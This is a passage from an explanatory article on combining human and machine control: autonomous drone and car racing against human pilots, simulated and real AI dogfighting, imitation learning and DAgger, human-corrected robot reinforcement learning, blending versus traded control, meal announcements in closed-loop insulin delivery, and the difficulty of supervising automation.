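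The researchers could trade speed against reliability by choosing a different network. Their most reliable one completed 38 of 43 flights and took about 23 seconds for the two laps. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of seven flights. It crashed both times because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, which made the readings meaningless, and the filter lost track of the drone. The team then made the filter rely on a model of the drone whenever the readings strayed too far from the model's predictions. The network completed all three of its remaining flights.

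No person was in MonoRace's control loop while it flew, but between flights people chose which network to race, diagnosed the crashes and recalibrated the camera after repairs. The tournament shows that a machine can fly such a course better than expert pilots without help in the air, but not that it could have prepared for the course without people.

The contest also kept much constant, including the positions of the gates. MonoRace's vision software and training both relied on the layout of the gates, contrary to the claim in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that it had no preloaded map. Bahnam and colleagues note that people adapt easily to gates of another shape, whereas MonoRace's corner detector depends on rectangular ones. MonoRace also could not detect other drones. In a race between four autonomous drones, it flew into one it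 was about to lap and came third.

A human pilot, MinChan Kim, won the next edition in January 2026, beating a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. The drone had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, according to the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that in the early heats Kim often let the drone lead, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and could not continue. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover after a fall but their drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting or turbulence from a nearby drone could also disrupt it.

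Kim did not race MonoRace, and one close match is weak evidence of which side is better on average. Still, the result fits Swift's defeats. The machines' advantage is speed on a clear course, and they lose mainly through collisions. A crash in a race loses one heat, but a delivery service could not accept even the record of MonoRace's most reliable network. That network failed on about one flight in nine, although most of those failures came from development work or hardware faults.

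### Racing cars

Full-size autonomous cars have come close to professional drivers without clearly passing them. The A2RL league races driverless single-seaters based on the Dallara Super Formula car. All teams use the same hardware, so differences between the autonomous cars come from software. At the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi, the league put the gap to a professional driver at about 10 seconds a lap in 2024 and 1.58 seconds in 2025. At Imola in Italy in September 2026, the fastest autonomous lap in testing came within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark by Super Formula driver Juju Noda, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). But Maher (2026), in *AI racing explained as 'robot' cars close in on F1 driver pace*, put the cars a few seconds slower than human drivers that month.

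Such figures depend heavily on how hard the human was driving. Awan (2025), in *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification*, reports that a car from the Italian team Unimore lapped Yas Marina in 58.87 seconds in October 2025, beating the 59.20 that a professional had set while collecting data. The next month Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver, lapped the same layout in 57.57 seconds. The two human laps were further apart than the autonomous lap was from either of them. Noda may also have been able to drive faster at Imola, in which case the true gap there was larger than 0.85 seconds.

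Kvyat set his lap in a demonstration against an autonomous car from the Technical University of Munich, whose best lap was 59.1 seconds, according to TUM MIRMI's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*. The autonomous car crossed the line first, but it had started ten seconds ahead, and Autosport reported that Kvyat made up nearly all of that over ten laps. Indy Autonomous Challenge's *AI Racecar Bests Human-Driven Lap Record at Autodromo di Modena* reports an earlier autonomous lap of 58.3 seconds against a human record of 59.3. However, the human drove a Lamborghini Huracán and the computer drove a purpose-built racing car, so the one-second difference is weak evidence of which was the better driver.

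A computer's shorter reaction time probably helps less in a car than in a drone, because a driver who knows the circuit can anticipate its bends. Much of the remaining skill is judging the tyres' grip, which changes with temperature, wear and weather, and reacting quickly is of limited use to a driver who has misjudged it.

The Imola race also exposed problems that may not show up in a single fast lap, as neither of the two fastest cars finished. A2RL (2026) reports that the Munich car dropped out of contention on the formation lap with a technical fault. Unimore led until its car suddenly slowed and the car following less than a second behind ran into it. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, won after qualifying almost three seconds a lap slower than Unimore. The race added other traffic, but the track was still familiar because the teams had spent nine days testing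 there beforehand.

### Air combat

The most lopsided result comes from simulated air combat. In August 2020 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which companies' programs flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. It had learned through reinforcement learning to fire very accurately during head-on passes, a tactic that safety rules forbid pilots to practise in real aircraft.

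The rules favoured the program. Each fight was between two aircraft with guns only, and the program received the exact position and speed of its opponent, while the pilot had to look for the program's aircraft. Nobody could die, so the program could pass very close to its opponent without risk. The trial shows a large advantage in aiming and manoeuvring when perception is perfect. It doesn't show how much of that advantage came from quick reactions and how much from better information, because the program had both.

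DARPA and the US Air Force then moved the work to a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Learned controllers first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 over California, and the two came within about 600 metres of each other. Over 21 flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Pilots were aboard the X-62A throughout and could have switched the controller off, but did not need to during the dogfights. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while software flew it through combat manoeuvres.

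The Air Force said it held the 2023 fights to test whether a learned controller could follow safety rules in the air, and the flights settled this for a small number of planned encounters. The Air Force did not announce who won, so the fights do not show whether a learned controller could repeat the 5–0 simulator result in real flight, where sensors are imperfect, several aircraft may be involved and an opponent may do something the designers never simulated.

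All these contests measured the person and the machine separately, so no race tested whether a pilot supervising MonoRace would have slowed it down or saved it from a crash.

### Why copying a teacher can go wrong

People can also influence a controller by teaching it before it is deployed. The simplest method is imitation learning, in which a person performs the task many times and a network learns to predict the person's action in each situation. In practice, simple imitation often performs much worse than the teacher. If the network can only copy, the teacher's skill might also seem to cap its performance, even when no person is in the final control loop.

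A controller that learns by imitating a human can make errors that lead it into situations the human never demonstrated. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem around 1990, when he trained a network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. A good driver stays in the lane, so his driving included no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau shifted and rotated the camera images to simulate mistakes, then calculated the steering that would correct each one.

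Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad the problem can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, and at each step the learner has a small probability ε of choosing wrongly in a situation like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, one mistake leaves it lost for the rest of the task. A mistake at the first step then spoils T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

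ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

The average number of spoiled steps grows with the square of the task's length. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, a task of 100 steps has about 0.5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 1,000 steps has about 50. At ten steps a second, these tasks take 10 seconds and 100 seconds.

The square describes a worst case, and later work has found both better and worse results. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra proved that with a suitable way of measuring errors during training, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length of the task, under certain conditions on the reward and the type of network. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie studied physical control and found systems in which any smooth, deterministic copy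 of a smooth teacher makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system tends to settle down after a disturbance. The second result is more relevant to a steering wheel or a robot arm, where actions vary continuously.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

The remedy is to teach the learner in the situations that it gets itself into. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in 2011. The learner first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the teacher records what the right action would have been in each situation that came up. The learner trains again on all the data so far, makes another attempt, and the cycle repeats. If J stands for the average total cost of a run, the guarantee has the form

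J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + u·T·ε + a constant

The error rate ε now refers to situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the teacher acts afterwards. The expected loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. If a teacher could always recover within five steps, the 1,000-step task with one mistake per 10,000 steps has an expected loss of about 0.5 steps instead of 50, leaving aside the constant.

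This depends on mistakes being recoverable. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can return, so u is small. A drone that hits a gate at 100 kilometres an hour is out of the race, and even the best teacher cannot recover it. In that case u is about as large as the number of steps left, and the error again grows with the square of the total number of steps.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game, with a person supplying the correct steering. After 15 rounds, the learner no longer fell off the track. A learner trained only on ordinary demonstrations hardly improved with more of them, because the good laps were all much alike.

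DAgger is awkward for a human teacher, however. The person has to say how they would steer while the learner is steering, and because they can't feel the effect of their own corrections, the actions they give may be poor. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over when the learner gets into trouble, steer back to safety and then return control. This is traded control during training, and the learner is trained on the stretches when the person was in control.

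Better corrections bring the learner closer to the teacher but don't train it to surpass the teacher. The guarantee is relative to the teacher's performance, and training rewards agreement with the teacher's actions. A learner can do slightly better than the teacher by averaging out random slips. If a person turns the wrong way once in ten attempts, the learner can copy the turn made in the other nine. But it cannot learn that the person's usual method is slow.

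### Using corrections without copying them

Reinforcement learning can go further because it scores the result. MonoRace had no human demonstrations to copy, and its reward did not depend on whether a pilot had ever tried a manoeuvre. But an untrained network must succeed by chance before it can learn from success. A simulated drone can crash many thousands of times without damage, but a real robot arm moving at random may break something and will almost never plug a memory card into a computer.

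Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine combined the two approaches in a system called HIL-SERL, described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A person first demonstrates a task about 20 or 30 times by moving the robot arm with a hand controller. The researchers also train a classifier to judge from camera images whether the robot has succeeded, which provides the reward. The robot then practises on the real task. When it gets stuck or is about to fail, the person briefly takes over. The learning program stores these corrections alongside the robot's own attempts and uses both to estimate which actions lead to success. As the robot improves, the person intervenes less often.

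The corrections show the robot useful places to explore, but it can abandon them if it finds something better. Training also favors speed, because the program discounts later rewards. If the discount were 2 per cent per step, at ten steps a second, a success after five seconds would be worth nearly three times as much as one after ten.

The researchers compared HIL-SERL with imitation learners that received a similar amount of human help. Some of the results, each from 100 trials, were as follows:

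| Task | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Time with imitation (seconds) | Time with HIL-SERL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clipping a cable into place | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

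Across all the tasks, average success rose from about 50 to 100 per cent, and the robots worked 1.8 times as fast. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the timing belt took six. A perfect score in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, which would matter on a production line. On the cable task, imitation already succeeded 95 times in 100, yet the time to complete the task still fell by two-fifths, so the gain in speed did not come only from correcting poor imitation.

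When the researchers replaced the human corrections with 200 demonstrations, the robot never managed to fit the dashboard. But Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the task to success, especially early on, because the program then overestimates how good the robot's own position was and its learning can become unstable.

The experiment doesn't measure the teachers' best times, and a person guiding a robot arm with a hand controller is slower and clumsier than the same person using their hands. HIL-SERL therefore shows that a learner can outdo a copy of its teacher, which is a weaker result than outdoing a skilled worker. In the drone races, a learned controller did outdo skilled humans, but it had no human teacher.

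Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, extended the approach in November 2025 to a large model that handles many household and factory tasks. In its method, Recap, the robot practises and people occasionally correct it, as in HIL-SERL. A second network estimates how close the robot is to finishing, and these estimates are used to label each action as better or worse than expected. The main model learns from both kinds of action and is then made to produce the better kind. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the company reported that Recap more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved failures. People supplied the first demonstrations and the corrections, but the finished controller did not have to wait for them or work at their pace.

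## When person and machine share one command

The people who corrected HIL-SERL and Recap could leave once training ended. In many other systems, the person and the machine both send commands to the plant while it runs. The designer needs a rule for combining the two commands or choosing between them when they differ.

### Averaging two commands

The simplest rule, called linear blending, takes a weighted average:

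u = α·u_human + (1 − α)·u_machine

The plant receives the command u, and α is the person's share of that command, between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the person has manual control, and at α = 0 the machine acts alone. Many robotics papers instead define α as the machine's share.

Blending can help because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a driver and a lane-keeping computer both aim for the right steering angle, and each misses by a random amount that averages zero. The driver's error variance (the average squared error) is 9 and the computer's is 1, so their typical errors are 3 degrees and 1 degree. If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the blend is

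variance = 9α² + (1 − α)²

Equal weights give a variance of 2.5, which is much better than the driver's 9 but worse than the computer's 1, so this is human augmentation without synergy. The best share for the driver is the computer's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 0.1 and gives a variance of 0.9. Any share above 0.2 makes the blend worse than the computer alone. The driver can therefore reduce the computer's variance by at most a tenth, and only if the designer knows both variances well enough to pick a small share.

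Even this gain depends on the two making different mistakes. Low sun may hide a lane marking from the driver and the camera at once, and a driver who trusts the computer may simply follow it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes

variance = 9α² + (1 − α)² + 6ρ·α(1 − α)

As the driver's share α rises from zero, the variance at first changes at a rate of 6ρ − 2, so it falls only if the correlation ρ is below 1/3, the ratio of the computer's typical error to the driver's. At a correlation of 0.2, the best share for the driver is about 0.05, which reduces the variance by less than 2 per cent. If ρ is 1/3 or higher, any positive share increases the variance. Above 1/3, a negative share would help in theory, but the car would then steer slightly away from wherever the driver pointed it.

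The analysis so far assumes normal driving. Suppose the camera fails and the computer's error variance jumps to 100. The driver alone would still have an error variance of 9, but a blend that gives the driver a tenth of the command would have a variance of about 81. The share that works best in normal driving leaves the driver with almost no control in the emergency, which is a good reason to let the share vary.

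### How designers set the weight

A fixed weight is nevertheless easy to build and study. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance*, had 24 people guide a robot arm around rings of targets with a hand controller. The robot's share of the command was 0, 40 or 80 per cent, and the robot was accurate and faster than a human expert. Movement times fell with each increase in its share. By the researchers' fitted formula, the hardest reaches took about 2.2 seconds with the person alone and 1.5 seconds with the robot at 80 per cent.

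The robot's own programmed time for those reaches was 1.2 seconds. The system blended positions, so a robot with an 80 per cent share went 80 per cent of the way to the target and stopped there until the person supplied the rest. Pan and colleagues did not test the robot alone, but the figures suggest a relative cap, with the pair slower than the robot would have been alone even though the robot made the person faster.

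A more flexible method lets the machine estimate the person's goal and take a larger share of control as its confidence grows. If a robot arm rates a cup and a bowl as almost equally likely targets, it leaves the movement to the person. Once the person is clearly steering the arm toward the cup, the robot does most of the reaching and grasping. But if the robot is confident about the wrong goal, it takes a large share of control when it should take a small one.

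Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tested a rule that doesn't require the robot to guess the goal. It compares the directions of the two commands. If θ is the angle between them, the person's share is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(6·cos θ))

The person's share of control rises with the angle between the two commands, from about 0.2 per cent when they point the same way to half at a right angle and 99.8 per cent when they are opposed. The person therefore gains control by disagreeing with the robot and loses it when the robot's command turns to match theirs.

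Haptic shared control sets the weight through physical force. A motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle the computer prefers while the driver holds the same wheel, which keeps its direct link to the road wheels. In a simplified model, the driver's arms and the motor act as two springs with stiffness k_h and k_m, each pulling the wheel towards a different angle. The wheel settles where the pulls balance, which is a blend with

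α = k_h / (k_h + k_m)

A driver whose arms are as stiff as the motor has half the control, and one who tenses their arms to three times the motor's stiffness has three-quarters. The driver can therefore change their share of control instantly, without pressing a button, and feels any disagreement as resistance in the wheel. The designer still sets the motor's stiffness, and a stiffer motor contributes more but is harder to overrule.

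### When the average hits the obstacle

All these methods can go wrong when there are two good answers with a bad one between them. Suppose a fallen branch blocks the path for 0.7 metres on either side of the centre line. The person steers to pass 1 metre to the left of centre and the machine 1 metre to the right. Either path would miss the branch. The blend passes 2α − 1 metres to the left of centre, so with equal weights the vehicle hits the middle of the branch. It hits some part of the branch for any α between 0.15 and 0.85.

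*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) traces the problem to linear blending's assumption that the operator and the machine each have only one possible plan. The formula cannot represent "left or right, but not the middle". The paper adds that it can be very hard to predict when such a collision will occur. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) describes a computer search for failures in a simulated robot arm. The search found collisions even when the simulated person behaved almost optimally, because the person and the robot had picked opposite sides of the obstacle.

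Linear blending is still among the most widely used methods, according to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026). That paper keeps the blend but adds a safety check after it, at the stage where software converts the desired movement of the robot's hand into joint movements. The check prevents the robot from carrying out a blend that would lead to a collision, but someone still has to choose which way the robot should go around the obstacle.

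Traded control removes the problem. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that switching is a special case of blending in which one party has full authority at any moment. With α limited to 0 and 1, the vehicle passes the branch on the left or the right.

Switching also gives up the benefit of averaging, but in the steering example this is only the difference between 0.9 and 1. The switch itself causes larger problems. Someone has to notice that the other party should have control, and a person who has been idle needs time to take over. The person may also be wrong about which mode the machine is in, and do something that would have been right in another mode. A driver who disagrees with the computer can just push a little harder on the wheel under haptic control, but has to take back the whole task under traded control.

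### The debate over the steering wheel

De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, researchers connected with Delft University of Technology, debated these drawbacks in front of their students for ten years before publishing the debate as *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022). They limit the term "shared control" to tasks that either party could do alone under the right conditions. This excludes warning systems, which leave the action to the driver, and the computers that stabilize fighter aircraft.

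Abbink argues for haptic shared control in any car whose driver remains responsible for it. In this argument, traded control works in airliners because pilots are selected and highly trained, follow strict procedures and usually have time to react, but drivers have none of these advantages. A driver who feels the computer's steering commands through the wheel stays involved and learns where the system is weak. Supporting this, in a simulator experiment the automation failed without warning just before a curve, and drivers with haptic guidance stayed on the road while all those who had handed over control drove off it.

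Abbink also cites a study in which drivers with haptic guidance kept their lane better than either drivers alone or the guidance system with nobody holding the wheel. The apparent synergy may reflect the system's deliberately small forces, which made it steer rather badly by itself. The study did not include an automatic system designed to drive without help.

De Winter replies that haptic guidance mostly improves things that a computer already does better alone. On a narrow simulated road, drivers were on average 8.7 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 with it. In the same study, they drove faster with guidance, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which offsets some of the safety benefit. If the driver tries to change lanes while the computer is steering to stay in the lane, the two pull against each other. Drivers who find this annoying may switch the system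 off.

The most important disagreement is about emergencies. De Winter uses a simulator study of emergency steering to avoid a pedestrian, and supposes that the computer steers correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1 per cent. The expected collisions in 1,000 emergencies are then:

| Arrangement | Collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Computer steers alone | 10 |
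| Haptic control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Haptic control with weak guidance | 228 |

The first figure follows from the assumptions. The researchers programmed the computer to avoid every collision when it worked and to cause one when it didn't, and they disconnected the steering wheel so that the driver could not interfere. The other two figures are more informative, because they show how often drivers spoiled a correct manoeuvre or failed to stop a wrong one. Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the debate, since they act only when a driver is already too slow. De Winter objects that this removes the cases where traded control does best. Both have a point. The collision figures are good evidence against sharing control in a manoeuvre that lasts a second or so, but they are little help in judging shared control over an hour in city traffic.

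Petermeijer finds that the two assume different driving conditions. Where the surroundings are simple or the automation is very capable, the car can alert the driver well before a takeover is needed. Drivers then make few mistakes in taking over, so traded control is better. Where the automation may reach its limits without warning, the driver needs to be holding the wheel already, so shared control is better. In the most complex traffic, drivers may have to take full manual control. Abbink accepts a similar boundary and agrees that traded control is best once manufacturers take responsibility for what the automation does.

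This is a sensible compromise, but it remains a hypothesis. Few experiments have compared the two arrangements using the same automation. In one that did, on a test track, the car's intended path ran uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers with traded control took over completely, while those with haptic control pushed against the wheel. The drivers preferred the haptic version. Petermeijer also warns of little evidence that holding the wheel keeps a driver's mind on the road. As automation improves, traded control should suit a wider range of roads.

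### What robot experiments have found

Experiments with remotely operated robots compare the arrangements more directly. In the best-known early one, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues at the University of Birmingham (*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, 2016) asked people to take a simulated wheeled robot through a maze and back. In one area, they added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made it navigate badly. In another, the operator had to judge whether pairs of rotated three-dimensional shapes were identical, which made driving hard.

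Each of the 23 people whose data were usable tried three arrangements. In teleoperation, they drove the robot with a joystick. In autonomy, they clicked on a destination and the robot drove itself there. In the third, they could switch between the two whenever they liked.

| Arrangement | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 429.6 | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy | 483.9 | 0.61 | 35.2 |
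| Operator chooses | 413.6 | 0.57 | 41.4 |

Letting operators switch between teleoperation and autonomy was faster than using either alone, and led to as few collisions as autonomy. Operators let the robot drive while they studied the shapes and took over when its sensor became noisy. Switching saved only 16 seconds compared with teleoperation, though, and people found it more demanding than autonomy.

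The conditions favoured switching because the person and the robot had trouble in different places, each problem was easy to notice, and everyone had practised with both problems beforehand. A person also chose the destinations in the autonomy condition, so no robot ran entirely alone. The experiment shows that trained operators can use a switch well when they can tell whether they or the robot are having trouble, but it does not test whether they would notice a hidden fault.

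In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2023) studied what happens when the machine makes mistakes. Thirteen people used a robot arm to sort three objects into coloured boxes. In manual control, they guided every movement. In what the researchers call shared control, the person moved the arm close to an object and the robot did the precise grasping and placing. Sheridan and Verplank would probably have called this trading, since the two acted in turn. In supervisory control, the robot did everything and the person watched for errors.

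When the robot made no errors, the task took an average of 116 seconds under manual control, 83 under shared control and 44 under supervisory control. Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. Participants also paid less attention under supervisory control, looking at the relevant parts of the screen 48 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent under manual control.

Lin and colleagues then made the robot err in one to three of its six actions. Tasks generally took longer as errors became more frequent, especially when the robot chose the wrong object, which was harder to correct than a missed grasp. Five of 78 trials failed with shared control and seven of 78 with supervisory control, too small a difference to favour either. When errors were frequent, five people still preferred supervisory control, as many as preferred manual control. Several seemed to find it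 easier to correct a robot occasionally than to guide it all the time. However, all the participants knew the robot might fail, and they could undo its mistakes if they caught them in time, which a driver often can't do.

In some tasks the choice between sharing and trading control hardly matters. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) had people wearing virtual-reality headsets steer a simulated robot through a forest. Their commands reached the robot after a one-second delay. The robot could navigate but could not detect pools of toxic waste, so the person had to keep it away from them. One group of 20 only drove, and another 20 also had to spot animals.

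With control switching, people took over the steering directly. With shared control, they indicated how far to one side the robot should go, and its route planner then applied a lower penalty to crossing that strip of ground. This avoids the problem of averaging, because the planner still chooses one complete path around the obstacles. With an earlier version, people felt they were fighting the robot.

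The first group finished in 283 seconds with shared control and 287 with switching. The second group took 324 seconds with shared control and 335 with switching. None of the differences in time, workload or exposure to waste were statistically significant, and preferences were evenly split. Under both arrangements the person could tell the robot about the pools and the robot could do the routine driving, which may explain why it mattered so little how their control was combined.

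Zhou and colleagues found larger differences with a newer kind of robot, controlled by a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements (a vision-language-action model). Fourteen people used it for simulated tasks such as putting cups on plates, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The robot had full control unless the person moved the joystick, in which case the system applied one of three rules.

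| Arrangement | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Person overrides the robot | 65.5% | 77.4% |

Nearly every combination beat both the person alone and the robot alone, even though people intervened less than half the time. The exception was the equal blend in simulation, which did no better than the person alone. One simulated task required a long movement directly against the robot's, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. The other two rules give the person nearly full control in that situation. Simple switching did best on the real arm, so the more sophisticated weighting had no consistent advantage.

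A robot that succeeds one time in twelve has plenty of room for improvement, so synergy is easy to find here. Zhou and colleagues also tested a much more capable robot on 30 chains of five tasks in a simulated kitchen. It completed 19 chains alone and 23 with an expert operator, who gave input on only 14 per cent of the steps. This suggests that a person can improve a good robot as well as a poor one, but a difference of four chains may be due to chance.

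Results also depend on the operator's skill and on what the researchers measure. On ten altered tasks in another simulator, an expert working alone succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 92.6 to 97.4 per cent for the combined arrangements, but took 46 seconds on average, compared with 11 to 13. A man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robot arms finished tasks faster with the robot's help but preferred to control the arm himself.

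### Announcing a meal to an insulin pump

In automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, the user can contribute without issuing any part of the continuous command. Most commercial systems that link a glucose sensor to an insulin pump are hybrid closed loops. They adjust insulin automatically between meals, but the user announces each meal and usually estimates its carbohydrates.

The announcement matters because the sensor registers a meal only after glucose starts to rise, and injected insulin then takes time to act. Suppose the sensor shows a clear rise 20 minutes after the first bite. A user who announces the meal 10 minutes before eating gives the software a 30-minute head start. A faster computer could not provide that head start, because the sensor's data does not yet show the meal.

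*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that users often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them, which worsens glucose control after meals. A fully closed loop does not need users to announce meals, although researchers disagree about how much other human input the term allows. The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that glucose is between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre.

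Even without announcements, automation can do much better than conventional treatment. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis spent 52.8 per cent of their time in range with a fully closed loop and 37.7 per cent with conventional insulin therapy, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day. Because these patients had type 2 diabetes and serious kidney disease, the size of the gain may not carry over to type 1.

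Running the same automated system with and without meal announcements can show how much the announcements help. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such trials of an open-source system that patients and their families helped to develop. In the longer trial, CLOSE-IT, adults with type 1 diabetes announced their meals for 12 weeks, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to continue or stop for another 12. At the end, time in range was 69 per cent with announcements and 66 per cent without. After adjustment the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, and the data are compatible with stopping causing anything from a loss of an hour and a half a day to a small gain.

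The other trial, with 16 adolescents at a residential camp, compared carbohydrate counts, rough meal announcements and no announcements for three days each. Average time in range ranged from 79.9 to 83.3 per cent across the three conditions, but the trial was too small and short to detect modest differences. CLOSE-IT is better evidence, though its results are preliminary and it excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

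Manufacturers are now testing similar systems. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses the first human trial of Medtronic's MiniMed Vivera algorithm. The trial tested glucose control with and without meal announcements in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, over three consecutive three-week phases. Early results suggest that the algorithm can keep glucose on target without the announcements.

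Insulin's slow action still limits what any algorithm can do after a large meal. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, adults ate a standard meal without the usual dose of insulin during an eight-hour session. Time in range was 39.9 per cent with standard insulin and 49.3 per cent with the faster kind. The analysis included only 17 people, so this difference could be due to chance, but control theory predicts a difference in this direction because faster insulin reduces the software's need for advance information about the meal.

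For now, most users supply that knowledge. In October 2026, Isaacs reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that automated systems still relied on announcements of both meals and exercise. Even CamAPS HX, which needs no meal announcements, has optional "Boost" and "Ease Off" buttons, according to *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*. These let the user temporarily make insulin delivery stronger or weaker while the algorithm continues to calculate the doses.

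## Why monitoring and taking over are hard

Supervisory control always leaves someone to watch for faults. A person with diabetes who no longer has to announce meals, for example, must still notice if the sensor or the pump fails. To rescue a failing system, the supervisor has to notice the fault, understand it, take over in time and act correctly. The rescue fails if any step fails, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A supervisor who succeeds at each step 84% of the time completes only about half of all rescues, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

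*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people find monitoring and taking over so difficult. The paper mainly concerns process industries, where operators watch over continuous production. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. This designer automates whatever is easy to specify and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of harder tasks, often with little support.

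### Noticing the fault

The supervisor of a reliable machine watches for failures that almost never happen. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. The supervisor therefore needs alarms to detect failures, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

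Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a tank has a leak that grows by 1 litre a minute every minute, and a controller keeps the level steady by opening the inlet valve. If the valve has 30 litres a minute to spare, the level gauge reads normally for half an hour. By then the valve is fully open, and the level starts to fall. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed having to keep opening it. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to track unusual movements in the plant as well as correct them, and to fail obviously.

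The best recent evidence on attention comes from partially automated cars, which steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on than in manual driving, by about half a standard deviation. Their mental workload was about the same, so supervising the car was no easier than driving it. In simulators they also did more unrelated things, such as using a phone, but the studies on real roads found no clear increase.

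Attention also seems to decline during a drive. Vasta and Biondi review two experiments that tested this. Zhang and others (2021) had 48 people drive for an hour while responding to test signals. Reactions were similar overall in manual and partially automated driving, but after 40 minutes they were slower with the automation. Miller and Boyle (2019) found that drivers' glances away from the road were longer in the last part of a drive than in the first when they used automation, but not when they drove manually. Neither experiment measured how often drivers missed a real fault, but drivers who look away for longer have less chance of seeing one.

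### Understanding what has gone wrong

A supervisor who hears an alarm knows only that something is wrong. Choosing a response takes situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening in the plant and its surroundings and how the situation is developing. People who control a plant by hand build this understanding as they work. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to respond to an alarm immediately doesn't have time to do this and must decide on minimal information.

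Drivers face the same problem when they do something else while the car drives itself. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier experiments, found that their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving. According to the review, adaptive cruise control manages only speed and distance, so drivers must keep watching the road, while high automation lets their attention go elsewhere.

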